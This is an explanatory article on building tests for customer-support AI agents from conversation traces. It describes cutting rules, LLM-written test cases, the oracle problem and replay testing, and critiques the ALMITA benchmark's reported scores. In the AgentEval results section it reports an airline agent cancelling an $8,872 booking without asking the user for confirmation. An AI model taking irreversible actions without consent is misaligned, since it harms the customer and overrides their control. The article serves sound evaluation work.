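# Extracting tests for AI agents from conversations with language models

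## From one conversation to several tests

An AI agent is a language model that talks with a user and can call tools. A tool is a function in another program, which might look up an order, cancel it or issue a refund. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which consists of the function's name and the values to fill in, such as an order number. The surrounding software runs the function and adds the result to the conversation, and the model reads it before continuing. Many agents work in customer support under a policy, which is the company's set of rules on who may have a refund, what the agent has to check first, and when it needs the customer's consent. Mistakes can be expensive because a wrong refund or cancellation may be impossible to reverse, as Lin, Yu and colleagues note in *AdaT²* (2026), a paper on testing these agents.

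Developers test an agent before release and again when they change its model, instructions or tools. Each test has an input for the agent and a label that defines a correct result: a reference reply, a particular tool call, or written criteria for passing and failing. Without a label, somebody has to read the new conversation each time the agent runs. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the same two parts as an input and the grading logic for the output.

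An agent's input is seldom a single message. Whether it should give a refund, for example, depends on what came earlier, including which order the customer named, what the database contained, and whether the customer agreed. A useful test input therefore often contains part of a conversation, and writing many of these by hand is slow. The alternative is to extract tests from conversations that already exist or that a language model can produce in bulk. A trace is the record of one conversation, containing the messages and, where visible, the tool calls and their results. A test extractor turns a trace into tests, and can be a fixed rule or another language model.

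### A refund, cut five ways

Suppose an online shop's policy lets a customer choose between a replacement and a refund if her order has not arrived ten days after dispatch and she gives a correct order number. This case resembles the running example in *Automated test generation to evaluate tool-augmented LLMs as conversational AI agents* (Arcadinho, Aparício and Almeida, 2024), a paper from the customer-service software company Zendesk.

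One conversation under this policy has eleven steps. The agent greets the customer (1). She writes that her order never came (2), and the agent asks for the order number (3). She gives the number, 4417 (4). The agent calls the lookup tool with that number (5), and the tool returns a record of one desk lamp, priced at 38 dollars, dispatched twelve days ago and not delivered (6). The agent explains that an order still missing ten days after dispatch qualifies for a replacement or a refund, and asks which she would like (7). She chooses the refund (8). The agent calls the refund tool for order 4417 (9), the tool returns "success" (10), and the agent tells her that her 38 dollars are on their way (11).

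Cutting a conversation after every customer message and every tool result produces several tests. In each test, the agent receives everything before the cut, called the prefix, as its history. The next step in the original conversation is the label.

| Cut after | Prefix | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | Greeting; complaint that the order never came | A reply that asks for the order number |
| Step 4 | Greeting; complaint; question about the order number; "4417" | A call to the lookup tool with 4417 |
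| Step 6 | Greeting; complaint; question about the order number; "4417"; lookup call; record of the lamp | A reply that states the ten-day rule and offers a replacement or a refund |
| Step 8 | Greeting; complaint; question about the order number; "4417"; lookup call; record of the lamp; offer; choice of the refund | A call to the refund tool for 4417 |
| Step 10 | Greeting; complaint; question about the order number; "4417"; lookup call; record of the lamp; offer; choice of the refund; refund call; "success" | A reply that confirms the refund of 38 dollars |

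In general, a conversation is a sequence of messages m₁, …, mₙ. Whenever mᵢ comes from the customer or a tool and mᵢ₊₁ comes from the agent, the rule yields one test with input (m₁, …, mᵢ) and label mᵢ₊₁. The greeting never becomes a label because no message comes before it.

A program can check the two tool-call labels exactly, by comparing the function's name and the order number. Labels that are sentences need a looser comparison. An agent that answers the third test with "Shall we send a new lamp, or would you rather have your money back?" has arguably done nothing wrong, though its reply shares few words with the original and leaves out the ten-day rule.

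The agent under test also did not take the steps in its prefix. In the fourth test, it receives a history in which another agent has already asked for the number, found the order and made the offer. This isolates the decision to call the refund tool, but it doesn't show whether the agent under test would have reached that point by itself. The five tests are not independent either, because a mistake in step 7 would be the label of one test and part of the history in two more.

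The tests also depend on what the trace contains. A tester who sees only the messages loses steps 5, 6, 9 and 10, and gets three tests from the same conversation instead of five. The label of the last test is the sentence about the 38 dollars, which an agent could write without calling the refund tool. Anthropic separates the transcript from the outcome for this reason. An agent may say that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

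### Cutting, writing test cases, extracting rules

Arcadinho and colleagues apply the cutting rule used in the example. This step doesn't use a language model, although one may have written the conversation. The rule takes little computation and produces the same tests each time, but the tests don't record what made the original reply correct. The label is at best a single example of good behaviour, and whoever compares the new reply with it has to work out which features matter.

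A language model can also read the trace and write a test case, instead of cutting the trace. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentEval, a testing tool that does this. Each test has a goal, suggested user messages, criteria for success and failure, and a limit on the number of turns. For the refund conversation, the goal might be to obtain a refund for a missing order. The user messages would be the complaint, the order number and the customer's choice of option. The agent would pass if it looked up the order, offered both options and issued the refund only after the customer had chosen it. It would fail if it issued the refund before asking.

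To run such a test, AgentEval starts a fresh session in which a language model plays the user and adapts the suggested messages to the agent's answers. The agent under test therefore writes all of its own replies. Another language model, the judge, then reads the finished conversation and returns pass, fail or inconclusive.

Here the language model decides which parts of the trace are requirements. Step 7 includes a time limit, two options and a question, and the criteria could require all of them or only one. When AgentEval replays a workflow it has observed, it keeps identifiers such as user IDs because they exist in the agent's database. It also writes the values the agent stated, such as a price or a status, into the failure criteria, so a run fails if the agent states a different value.

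AgentEval also writes tests that depart from the trace. In one of them the user of an airline agent asks for "the details of my reservation" before anyone has established which reservation. The agent passes if it asks for a reservation ID or offers to look one up first, and fails if it shows the details of some booking anyway. For a departure like this the trace may contain no reply to copy, and the expected behaviour then comes from the generator. (Generator here means the language model that wrote the conversation, the label or the test, as the case may be.)

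A language model can also extract a general rule from the conversation and write new tests for it. In the AdaT² method of Lin and colleagues, a rule states one condition and the behaviour expected when it holds. The rule from step 7 might be "If an order has not arrived ten days after dispatch, the agent offers a replacement or a refund." The model leaves out the lamp, its price and the order number because they don't affect the condition. The generator can then write one test about a different order fifteen days after dispatch and another about an order three days after dispatch.

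Those two orders lie on opposite sides of a boundary between requests that the agent must treat differently. In an example from the AdaT² paper, a user has a reservation with two business-class flights, and the policy requires all flights in a reservation to have the same cabin class. The agent may move both flights to economy, but it must refuse a request to move only the first.

Rule extraction is the hardest step for the language model, because the rule covers far more cases than the trace contained. One refund at twelve days is compatible with a limit of ten days, a limit of seven, or no limit. The extractor can pick the right one only because the agent happened to state it in step 7. Lin and colleagues rely on the fact that agents often state their conditions, for instance when they explain a refusal. If the agent had only asked "replacement or refund?", the extractor might have found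 no rule, or a rule without a time limit. Even a correct rule is not yet a usable test, since the shop's database may contain no order that was dispatched three days ago. Roughly, a test is valid if the facts it assumes are true and its label matches what the agent is required to do, though studies define validity somewhat differently.

### The oracle problem

However a test is made, somebody or something has to supply the right answer. In software engineering, a test oracle is a procedure that tells correct behaviour of a system from incorrect behaviour, and the oracle problem is the difficulty of obtaining one. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues treat an oracle D as a function that accepts or rejects a behaviour a, and compare it with a ground truth G that is always right but unknowable except in trivial cases. D is sound if everything it accepts is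 correct (D(a) implies G(a)), and complete if it accepts everything correct (G(a) implies D(a)).

A label that demands the exact words of step 3 is sound, as long as asking for the order number was right, but it is badly incomplete. It fails every correct agent that phrases the question differently, and each of those verdicts is a false alarm. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) considers the problem especially acute for agents, because the same request can have many acceptable replies, and which ones are acceptable may depend on the context and the user. Loosening the comparison improves completeness, but it doesn't correct a label whose content was wrong from the start.

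Oracles can come from a specification, from obvious signs of trouble such as a crash, or from a person's judgement. Barr and colleagues also describe derived oracles, which testers obtain from an existing artefact such as an earlier version of the system. Labels from conversations are mostly derived oracles, and a study of ordinary software shows a risk of using these. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) put deliberate faults into 145 past code changes from the Python projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. A language model then wrote tests from the faulty code without seeing the correct version. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests enforced the fault, meaning they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it.

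The experiment somewhat favours that result, because the model kept revising each test until it passed on the code it was given, and the researchers used only faults that the projects' own tests had missed. But existing generators of such tests also work this way, and a test extractor that uses the agent's next message as its label likewise assumes that the observed behaviour was intended.

Some studies use an auditor to check whether the tests and verdicts are right. The auditor is a language model that reads the agent's policy, code and data, which the tester does not see. This makes it a better-informed oracle, but its judgments are still a language model's and not ground truth.

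### Where the conversations come from

How reliable the next message is as a label depends on who wrote the agent's side of the conversation. In a generated conversation, a language model writes everything, including the customer's messages, the agent's messages and the tool results. Arcadinho and colleagues use the next message as the label because, they write, such conversations "exemplify correct flows". There is reason to expect this, because their generator turns a written procedure into a diagram of its branches and follows one path through the diagram. But the generator can skip a step or invent a detail. A language model may also have written the procedure, and the lookup that returns order 4417 doesn't query a real database.

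Recorded conversations contain messages from real users. hamel.dev's *How do I debug multi-turn conversation traces?* (2025) recommends "N-1 testing", in which the tester gives the agent the first N-1 turns of a real conversation and examines what it does next. According to the page, this is less flexible than having a language model simulate the user but often works better. The real conversation provides a realistic prefix, but the agent's recorded replies came from whichever version was running that day, and possibly nobody has checked them against the policy. A satisfied customer is weak evidence that the agent followed the policy, since customers also like refunds that break the rules.

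The recorded reply is often the mistake itself. Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks from real failures and to turn users' bug reports into test cases. When a test comes from a failure, the recorded reply cannot serve as the label, so the right answer has to come from somewhere else. The place to cut the conversation is just before the first failure because, as hamel.dev points out, later failures often follow from it.

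In an exploratory session, a language model plays the user and talks with the agent under test to find out what the agent does. AgentEval begins with one session about what the agent can do, two that carry an ordinary task to the end, and one that repeats an earlier request to see whether the outcome stays the same. A planner then reads the traces so far and picks something they do not cover. For most agents, the budget is twelve sessions of at most six turns each.

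These replies accurately show how the agent behaves now, so they suit regression testing, which checks whether a later version behaves differently. They show correct behaviour only where the agent is correct. The AdaT² paper explicitly assumes that the agent complies with its policy in most conversations, so faults are rare. It also cites benchmarks on which agents often fail to comply. Both can be true, but then whether the assumption holds depends largely on the agent.

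The AgentEval results give some idea of how often the assumption fails. Lin and colleagues tested four customer-service agents from τ³-bench, a public benchmark, with at most 100 tests per agent in each of five repetitions. Some of the tests were designed to provoke mistakes. A manual check confirmed a real fault in 86 of the runs, which numbered at most 2,000. This count leaves out any faults the judge missed. The assumption looks reasonable for these agents, but the exceptions are not trivial. The airline agent cancelled an $8,872 booking without asking for confirmation, in a test where the user was to withdraw the request in the next turn. The retail agent quoted a price difference of $7.01 instead of the correct $8.01. If that reply had appeared during exploration, AgentEval's rule about stated values could have put $7.01 into the criteria, and an agent that gave the correct figure would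 then have failed.

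## ALMITA: tests cut from generated customer-support conversations

AgentEval learns from a working agent, so it can copy the agent's mistakes, such as a wrong price, into a test. Arcadinho and colleagues avoid this by not using a working agent. Instead, GPT-4 invents a customer's problem, writes a procedure for solving it, and writes a conversation in which an imaginary agent follows the procedure. Any errors in the labels therefore come from GPT-4.

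They used this method to build ALMITA (Automated benchmark of Language Models for Intelligent Tool-augmented Agents), a set of 1,420 tests. Two annotators removed faulty material during the process. A second set, auto-ALMITA, has 2,696 tests and no human filtering.

### From a support problem to a conversation

GPT-4 is first prompted for problems that might make someone contact customer support, at businesses from banks to internet providers. Each problem, such as "order not received", is called an intent in the paper. GPT-4 then writes two procedures per intent. It has to write as a particular company with fixed processes, and it has to state the policy itself rather than include a step like "explain the company's policy". It must also settle every condition inside the procedure, because a condition like "if the policy allows it" would leave no label clearly right or wrong. The procedures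 that passed review average 315 words and 11 steps. A company can supply its own intents and procedures instead.

GPT-4 next lists the tools the procedure requires, with a name, a description, parameters and an output type for each. It later makes up what these tools return.

The procedure then becomes a flowgraph, a diagram whose nodes are the agent's actions and whose edges are the answers from the customer or a tool. In the flowgraph for a missing order, the agent greets the customer, asks for the order number and calls the lookup tool. If the tool finds the order, the agent asks whether the customer wants to cancel it or have a refund; otherwise, the agent asks for a correct number and tries again. GPT-4 converts the flowgraph into a conversation graph, in which the customer's messages are nodes too, so a path through the graph reads like a dialogue. A conversation graph has 23 nodes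 on average.

A program discards graphs that break certain structural rules. For example, a flowgraph must have exactly one opening message, and a conversation graph must end each branch with a message from the agent. These rules cover only the graph's form, so the program would keep a well-formed graph even if GPT-4 had written the wrong time limit for refunds into a node.

Up to this point, both sides follow the procedure. A program then goes through the agent's nodes and, with a set probability (for example, 20%), attaches a customer message that either departs from the procedure or attacks the agent. The agent's next node is always the same instruction, to say that it is only here to help with the original issue. The label for these turns comes from this instruction whatever the customer asked, so an agent that kindly answers a harmless side question would fail. This is at least consistent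 with the prompt for the agents under test, which states that they only know about the procedure.

A program then chooses paths through the graph by a weighted random walk. Each node n has a weight wₙ, which is one plus the number of earlier visits. At a fork, the program picks node n with probability

P(n) = (1/wₙ) / Σ(1/w_c),

where the sum runs over all nodes c that can come next. At the question "cancel or refund?", both answers start with a probability of 1/2. Once a walk has gone to the cancellation, that node has a weight of 2, and the next walk goes to the refund with a probability of 2/3.

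The same formula keeps the walk from repeating a failed lookup forever. Starting from fresh weights, the lookup fails with probability 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4, so the chance of three failures in a row is 1 in 24. The weights favour nodes that earlier walks missed, but they do not guarantee that the walks will visit any particular node, let alone every combination of branches. Arcadinho and colleagues' claim that the sampling ensures coverage of the paths is therefore a little too strong.

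In the last writing step, GPT-4 writes the dialogue from the conversation graph, a path and the tool descriptions, inventing names, order numbers and tool results. The prompt's only example of a finished conversation contains an error. Its path follows the branch where the lookup finds no order, but the tool returns an item with the status "shipped", and the agent still answers that it couldn't find the order. A test cut at that point would fail an agent that read the record correctly. The paper doesn't say whether GPT-4 repeated this mistake elsewhere.

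The prompt also requires a message to the customer after every tool result, although the conversation graph allows two tool calls in a row. If GPT-4 followed this instruction, no test in ALMITA requires an agent to look something up and then act on it with a second call before messaging the customer.

### The cut itself

The extractor applies the cutting rule from the refund example. The appendix prints eight prompts, which cover the intents, procedures, tools, two kinds of graph, conversations with and without graphs, and the agent under test. It has no prompt for the extractor, which the paper describes as a plain cutting rule. (The prompt for the disruptive customer messages is missing too, although a language model did write those.)

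Whether the labels are right therefore depends on the earlier steps: the prompts, the checks on the graphs, and the two annotators.

The annotators reviewed each item independently, then discussed their assessments. If either of them still considered an item wrong, it was out. This rule probably cost some good items, but for a test set that is the better mistake to make. The counts at each stage were:

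| Stage | Generated | After automatic checks | After manual review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intents | 84 | – | – |
| Procedures | 168 | – | 132 |
| Procedures with tools | 132 | 98 | 70 |
| Flowgraphs | 70 | 55 | 49 |
| Conversation graphs | 49 | 33 | 33 |
| Conversations | 217 | – | 192 |
| Tests | 1,420 | – | – |

The row for conversations is the most relevant to the labels. The annotators rejected 25 of the 217 conversations, or about one in nine, even though GPT-4 had written them from procedures and graphs that had already passed review.

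Nobody reviewed the tests separately. Once a conversation passed, all of its cuts went into the set, about 7.4 per conversation. The 1,420 tests cover only 14 intents and 18 procedures. Each procedure has one conversation graph and about 79 tests, many of which repeat the same decision with different names and order numbers.

The paper doesn't fully explain how 49 conversation graphs became 18. According to its text, the automatic checks removed 16 and the annotators another 7, which would leave 26, but its table lists 33 after both steps. This discrepancy affects the main argument for using graphs, though it seems like a small slip.

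### Do the graphs help?

Arcadinho and colleagues removed the graphs, the disruptive messages and the path sampling, and had GPT-4 write conversations directly from the same 70 procedures. The same annotators accepted 34 of 50 such conversations (68%), compared with 192 of 217 (88%) when graphs were used.

The comparison favours the graphs, because the annotators had already thrown out bad graphs before GPT-4 wrote those 217 conversations. They kept 49 of the 55 flowgraphs that passed the automatic checks, so the paper corrects for this by multiplying 192/217 by 49/55 and gets about 78% (79% with ordinary rounding). That is still above 68%, but the 68% comes from a small sample, and a standard 95% interval for 34 out of 50 runs from about 54% to 79%.

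The correction leaves out the conversation graphs. If the annotators removed none of them, as in the table, nothing changes. If they removed 7 of 33, as in the text, the same calculation needs another factor of 26/33, and the result is 62%. The graphs would then have produced slightly fewer valid conversations than direct writing, at least without people to weed out the bad graphs. (This last figure is not in the paper. It assumes, like the paper's own correction, that a rejected graph would have produced only invalid conversations.)

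Graphs also make the conversations easier to review. The annotators reviewed only 50 of the directly written conversations because they found them much harder and slower to check. With a graph, a reviewer can check the logic once and then compare each conversation with its path. Direct writing also gives no control over which branches appear, so GPT-4 could write fifty conversations about missing orders in which the lookup always succeeds. The experiment supports using graphs to aid human review and coverage, but it doesn't settle whether they make GPT-4's conversations more accurate without any human review.

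### Seven scores for one agent

Each agent under test receives the procedure, the list of tools and the prefix, and must either reply or call a tool. Arcadinho and colleagues compute seven scores, and it matters which tests each score counts:

- Reply recall: among tests whose label is a reply, the share in which the agent replied instead of calling a tool.
- Correct reply: among tests in which the label and the agent's output are both replies, the share in which the two match.
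- Tool recall: among tests whose label is a tool call, the share in which the agent called some tool.
- Correct tool: among tests in which the label and the output are both tool calls, the share in which the agent called the right tool.
- Correct parameters: among tests in which the agent called the right tool, the share in which it filled in the right values.
- Test correctness: the share of all tests in which everything is right, meaning either a matching reply or the right tool with the right values.
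- Conversation correctness: the share of conversations in which the agent passed every test.

Two replies match if their BERTScore is at least 0.55. BERTScore measures similarity using BERT, an older language model that represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. It pairs the words of one sentence with their closest counterparts in the other, so paraphrases can score highly. It is weak at detecting small differences that reverse the meaning, such as the "not" that separates "Your refund has not gone through" from "Your refund has gone through". The researchers set the threshold after looking at some examples, and they report no comparison with human verdicts on the same replies.

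They tested five models from 2023 and 2024, and ran GPT-4o twice. In the second run, GPT-4o used its built-in function calling instead of writing tool calls as ordinary text. All figures are percentages.

| Agent | Test correctness | Conversation correctness | Reply recall | Correct reply | Tool recall | Correct tool | Correct parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.9 | 14.1 | 92.7 | 75.2 | 96.7 | 99.8 | 92.2 |
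| GPT-4o, function calling | 88.0 | 15.6 | 92.9 | 74.8 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 86.6 |
| Mistral NeMo | 84.7 | 7.3 | 92.0 | 65.0 | 89.8 | 99.5 | 92.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 83.3 | 10.4 | 88.0 | 60.3 | 96.2 | 99.8 | 90.5 |
| GPT-4 | 76.9 | 4.2 | 53.2 | 77.7 | 98.1 | 99.8 | 93.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.1 | 1.6 | 74.8 | 53.5 | 72.1 | 90.8 | 85.9 |

These models are long out of date, so their results are mainly useful for understanding the tests. GPT-4 has the highest score for correct replies, but that score covers only the tests in which it replied, about half of those that required a reply. In the rest, it called an unnecessary tool. GPT-4 also wrote the labels, and Arcadinho and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour the GPT models in the comparison of replies.

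The paper's strongest conclusion, based on conversation correctness, is that these agents would very likely fail at some step of a real conversation. That may well have been true in 2024, but the score is weak evidence for it. Each test starts from the original history, so no agent ever conducted a whole conversation. A reply also counts as a failure if it falls below the similarity threshold, even if it would have satisfied a customer. By the printed scores, GPT-4o passed about 70% of the tests that expected a reply (0.927 × 0.752). In a conversation with five such tests, it would pass all five only about 16% of the time if its failures were independent, even with perfect tool calls. The low conversation scores could therefore come largely from the way the tests compare sentences.

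### The test scores contradict the other columns

A more serious problem is that the test correctness column is inconsistent with the rest of the table. The version that Arcadinho and colleagues published at the GenBench workshop in November 2024 has the same numbers, so a misprint in the preprint doesn't explain the inconsistency. The calculations below are not in the paper, but they use only its definitions and printed percentages.

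By those definitions, an agent passes a reply test if it replies and the reply matches. For Llama 3.1 8B, this gives 0.748 × 0.535, or 40.0%. It passes a tool test if it calls a tool, the tool is the right one, and the values are right, which gives 0.721 × 0.908 × 0.859, or 56.2%. If r is the share of tests whose label is a reply, then

test correctness = r × 40.0% + (1 − r) × 56.2%.

Whatever r is, the result lies between 40.0% and 56.2%, but the paper reports 73.1%. That is higher than the model's tool recall of 72.1%, so the model could not have reached it even if every tool call it made had been perfect.

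The next table repeats this calculation for every agent and for both sets of tests. "Limit" is the higher of the two products, which is the highest test correctness the other scores allow.

| Agent | ALMITA: limit | ALMITA: reported | auto-ALMITA: limit | auto-ALMITA: reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.0 | 88.9 | 71.8 | 85.4 |
| GPT-4o, function calling | 83.3 | 88.0 | 67.5 | 82.9 |
| Mistral NeMo | 82.3 | 84.7 | 67.7 | 81.3 |
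| Claude 3 Sonnet | 86.9 | 83.3 | 74.9 | 78.9 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1 | 76.9 | 74.0 | 75.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.2 | 73.1 | 51.6 | 73.4 |

Three of the six agents exceed their limit on ALMITA, and all six do on auto-ALMITA. Rounding can't explain this, since it shifts the limits by a few tenths of a point at most. The three ALMITA results within the limit are also inconsistent with each other. GPT-4o and GPT-4 took the same tests, but GPT-4o's 88.9% is possible only if almost none of the labels are replies, while GPT-4's 76.9% requires about 28% of them to be replies.

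The conversation scores lead to a separate contradiction. GPT-4o got 14.1% of 192 conversations right, which is 27, so it failed the other 165. Each of those must contain at least one failed test, but if GPT-4o passed 88.9% of 1,420 tests, it failed only about 158. A different number of conversations is unlikely to explain this, because all six conversation scores correspond to whole numbers out of 192.

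The most obvious way to loosen the printed definition of test correctness is to count any reply as correct when the label is a reply, whatever its wording, but this doesn't fit the scores. About 91% of the labels would have to be replies to produce Llama's score, but only about 37% to produce GPT-4's.

The test scores are probably wrong, because the other columns are fairly consistent with each other. Suppose two thirds of the labels are replies, as in the paper's short example of how the extractor works. GPT-4o would then pass about 76% of the tests. With 7.4 tests per conversation and independent failures, it would get 0.76^7.4, or about 13%, of the conversations entirely right, close to the reported 14.1%. A pass rate of 88.9% would give about 42%. For the other five agents, the estimate is below the reported conversation score, as expected if failures tend to cluster in the same conversations.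 This calculation is rough and doesn't identify the mistake, but the tests are public, so anyone can run an agent on them and recompute all seven scores.

### The set without human filtering

Having people review every stage reduces the work the method saves, so Arcadinho and colleagues also ran the pipeline on the same 84 intents with only the automatic checks. The resulting dataset, auto-ALMITA, covers 52 intents and 63 procedures, with 407 conversations and 2,696 tests. The six agents rank in the same order by test correctness on auto-ALMITA as on the curated set, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.98. They take this as a sign that fully automatic test sets lead to similar conclusions as curated ones.

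Six agents are a small sample for such a claim, and two of them are the same model with different ways of calling tools. The correlation also uses the one column that contradicts the others. ALMITA and auto-ALMITA rank the agents less consistently on conversation correctness. GPT-4o with function calling comes first on ALMITA and second on auto-ALMITA, and Claude 3 Sonnet and Mistral NeMo trade places. The correlation for this score, calculated from the printed tables, is about 0.84.

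GPT-4 generated both sets from the same intents, so their agreement is not between independent sources. Even if they were independent, two sets can rank agents similarly while many of their labels are wrong.

All six agents fill in the right values less often on auto-ALMITA than on the curated set, and five of them also choose the right tool less often. GPT-4o's score for filling in values falls from 92.2% to 84.4%, and with function calling from 86.6% to 72.2%. Wrong labels would lower the scores, since an agent that reads an order number correctly is marked wrong if the label has a different number. Harder procedures would also lower them, and auto-ALMITA includes many procedures that the curated set does not. The paper acknowledges some loss of quality but doesn't separate the two causes. An annotator could do so by reading a sample of the tests that agents failed only in the automatic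 set.

### Stated limitations and later use

Arcadinho and colleagues list several limitations of their work. They did not measure how diverse the tests are, they had few annotators and few annotations, and they gave every agent the same prompt. They used only GPT-4 to generate the tests, and suggest repeating the process with other models and pooling the results. They also think some of the metrics may be too strict, since a procedure can allow replies or actions other than the one in the label, and they would like a future version to weigh how severe a mistake is.

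Zendesk kept the approach. *Building realistic multi‑turn tests for AI agents*, by Almeida (2025), one of the ALMITA paper's three authors, presents it as a method that supports the company's goal of reliable agents.

*Pre-Act* (Rawat, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used ALMITA to compare two ways of prompting an agent. With ReAct, the agent writes a short thought before each action. With Pre-Act, the method the paper introduces, it writes a plan for all the remaining steps and revises the plan after each one. On 1,100 test items from ALMITA, Llama 3.1 8B chose the right action 15% of the time with ReAct and 28% with Pre-Act. GPT-4 Turbo went from 44% to 54%. The labels were the same in all these runs, so a score on ALMITA depends on the prompt as well as the model. The ranking in the 2024 paper might have been different with another prompt.

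Rawat and colleagues also wanted to run complete conversations, which required working tools. They used only five of ALMITA's 18 use cases and removed the others by hand because they were similar to one another or lacked tools or workflow information. They don't say how many they removed for each reason, but the similarities suggest that even the 18 procedures overlap.

In these complete conversations, GPT-4 played the customer and judged whether the agent had reached the goal. GPT-4 Turbo reached it 32% of the time with ReAct and 64% with Pre-Act. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the 2024 conversation scores, because the models, tasks and scoring methods differ. But they are consistent with the suspicion that requiring every reply to match its label makes agents look worse at finishing a task than they are.

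A test can avoid overly strict labels by accepting more than one response. *CallBench* (2026), a benchmark of 50,000 Chinese phone dialogues for assistants that answer calls for a phone's owner, also scores an assistant turn by turn, but it defines no correct action for any turn. A judge reads the history, the caller's latest words, the owner's instructions for such calls and the assistant's response, and scores the response against a rubric. However, a mistake by the judge distorts the score as much as a wrong label would.

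## Replaying recorded conversations one turn at a time

A company whose agent already talks to customers can make tests by cutting its recorded conversations, in which a working agent wrote the replies, instead of inventing conversations as the ALMITA researchers did. hamel.dev recommends this practice and calls it N-1 testing. *Automate Multi-Turn Agent Testing with Conversation History in Agentforce* (Martinez, 2025) describes how Salesforce's Testing Center uses the first N turns to test turn N+1. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Conversations* (Abdallah, 2025), a guide from the software company Langfuse, calls the practice N+1 evaluation.

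Most of what companies publish about these products is documentation, which explains the features but doesn't report how many real faults the tests find.

### From a chat to a test

UiPath's *Evaluating conversational agents* describes one such product from start to finish. Suppose the shop from the refund example builds its agent there.

The developer opens a debug chat and plays the customer whose lamp never came. A side panel lists each tool call with its values and output, so she can check that the agent looked up order 4417. After the agent explains the ten-day rule and offers a replacement or a refund, she selects "Add to evaluation set". UiPath then saves the earlier turns as the history, her last message ("4417") as the input, and the agent's response as the expected response, which she can edit.

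Next she decides whether each tool runs for real during the test or returns an output that she defines. She should define the lookup tool's output, because by next week the real database may list the lamp as delivered, and the expected response would then be wrong. If the refund tool runs for real, it could pay out 38 dollars every time she tests.

She also chooses how to evaluate the responses. An exact check or a judge can compare the new response with the expected one. Or she can write notes on the behaviour she wants, which an evaluator uses to assess all the agent's steps. She then runs one test or the whole set and reads the actual and expected outputs. She can also add a second model and run the same set on both.

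UiPath suggests saving a conversation after a successful interaction, and the developer's judgment that it was successful is the only check on the expected response. If the agent had mistakenly offered a refund eight days after dispatch and the developer hadn't noticed, that offer would now be the expected response.

### Tests of change and tests of correctness

An unedited test of this kind is a regression test, so whether its verdict is right depends on the recorded answer:

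| | New version answers the same way | New version answers differently |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded answer was right | Correct pass | Fail, usually deserved |
| Recorded answer was wrong | Undeserved pass | Fail, possibly a false alarm |

If five of 100 such tests recorded a mistake, a new version that fixes those five mistakes and changes nothing else scores 95%. It looks worse than a version that repeats every old answer, which scores 100%.

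The tests are still useful to a developer who wants the agent's behaviour to stay the same, for instance after switching to a cheaper model or shortening the instructions. Each failure shows her a changed reply, and she can judge whether it is better than the old one. Martinez calls this a "non-regression test". Wrong labels do limited harm here as long as somebody reads the failures, but the tests won't catch an old mistake that the new version repeats.

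Even correct labels become outdated. If the shop extends its limit from ten days to fourteen, the recorded offer at twelve days becomes a mistake. Abdallah expects today's test cases to be outdated in three months.

A failure may also be due to chance, because an agent can answer the same prefix differently each time. *Agent Testing*, documentation from the voice-agent company ElevenLabs, describes running a test up to 20 times and reporting the share of passes. A small number of runs can still mislead, since an agent that passes 90% of the time has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of passing five runs out of five.

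The sample test file from Martinez shows how easily the two purposes get mixed up. In the conversation behind it, a guest of a fictitious resort asks whether he can bring his cat, and the agent replies that the resort doesn't allow pets. One test puts this reply into the history, asks "What did you answer to the question regarding the cat?" and expects the agent to repeat the ban. An agent that can read its own history would pass even if the resort did allow cats. Another test asks the agent whether it gave the check-in times accurately and expects a yes.

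These tests check whether the agent remembers the conversation, although Martinez says they verify that it answered the pet question correctly. A test of the pet policy would have to cut the conversation one step earlier, right after the guest asks about the cat, and take its label from the resort's rules.

Academic researchers also use recorded replies as labels. They usually evaluate conversational recommender systems, which suggest things like films in a dialogue, by taking the next recorded utterance as the expected output. *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) lists reliance on recorded datasets as one of this method's two key limitations.

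### Starting from a failure

With ElevenLabs, a developer can create a test from a call in which the agent did badly. The product fills in the conversation, and the developer defines the expected behaviour.

For a next-reply test, the tester writes success criteria in plain language and adds an example of a good reply and a bad one. A judge then compares the agent's next message with the criteria and examples. For a tool-call test, the tester names the tool and sets a rule for each value. The rule can require an exact match, a pattern such as "ORD-" followed by eight digits, or a judge's approval.

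Writing the label by hand removes one source of error, but the criterion can still be poor. In an example from Abdallah, a user tells a cooking assistant that his doctor wants him to eat less processed food because of his blood pressure. He then asks for loaded nachos, and the assistant gives him a recipe. The test cuts the conversation before the recipe and checks whether the new response acknowledges the user's dietary restrictions. A response that mentions his blood pressure and then gives him the same recipe would arguably pass.

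hamel.dev advises reproducing the failure with the simplest test case before building one with a long history. If a shopping bot states the wrong return policy on turn 4, the developer can ask it, "What is the return window for product X1000?" If the answer is still wrong, the earlier turns didn't cause the failure, and the short test is easier to debug and label. If the answer is right, something in the earlier turns contributed to the failure, and she can restore turns until it comes back. The nachos failure can't be reduced to one turn, because the recipe is wrong only because of the remark about the doctor.

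### What a fixed history hides

*Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on multi-turn interaction, calls this kind of evaluation static because the model's response doesn't affect later turns. For *CONFETTI* (Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues, 2025), a team at Amazon had people write both sides of 109 conversations, then cut the conversations into 506 tests of function calls. The team preferred fixed histories because a simulated user makes errors of its own, which can obscure how well the agent did.

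A tester could also keep only the user's recorded messages and let the new agent write all the replies. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a benchmark for spoken dialogue, avoids this because the recorded messages may stop making sense once a reply differs from the original. For example, if the new agent asked the customer with the missing lamp for her email address, her recorded answer would still be "4417".

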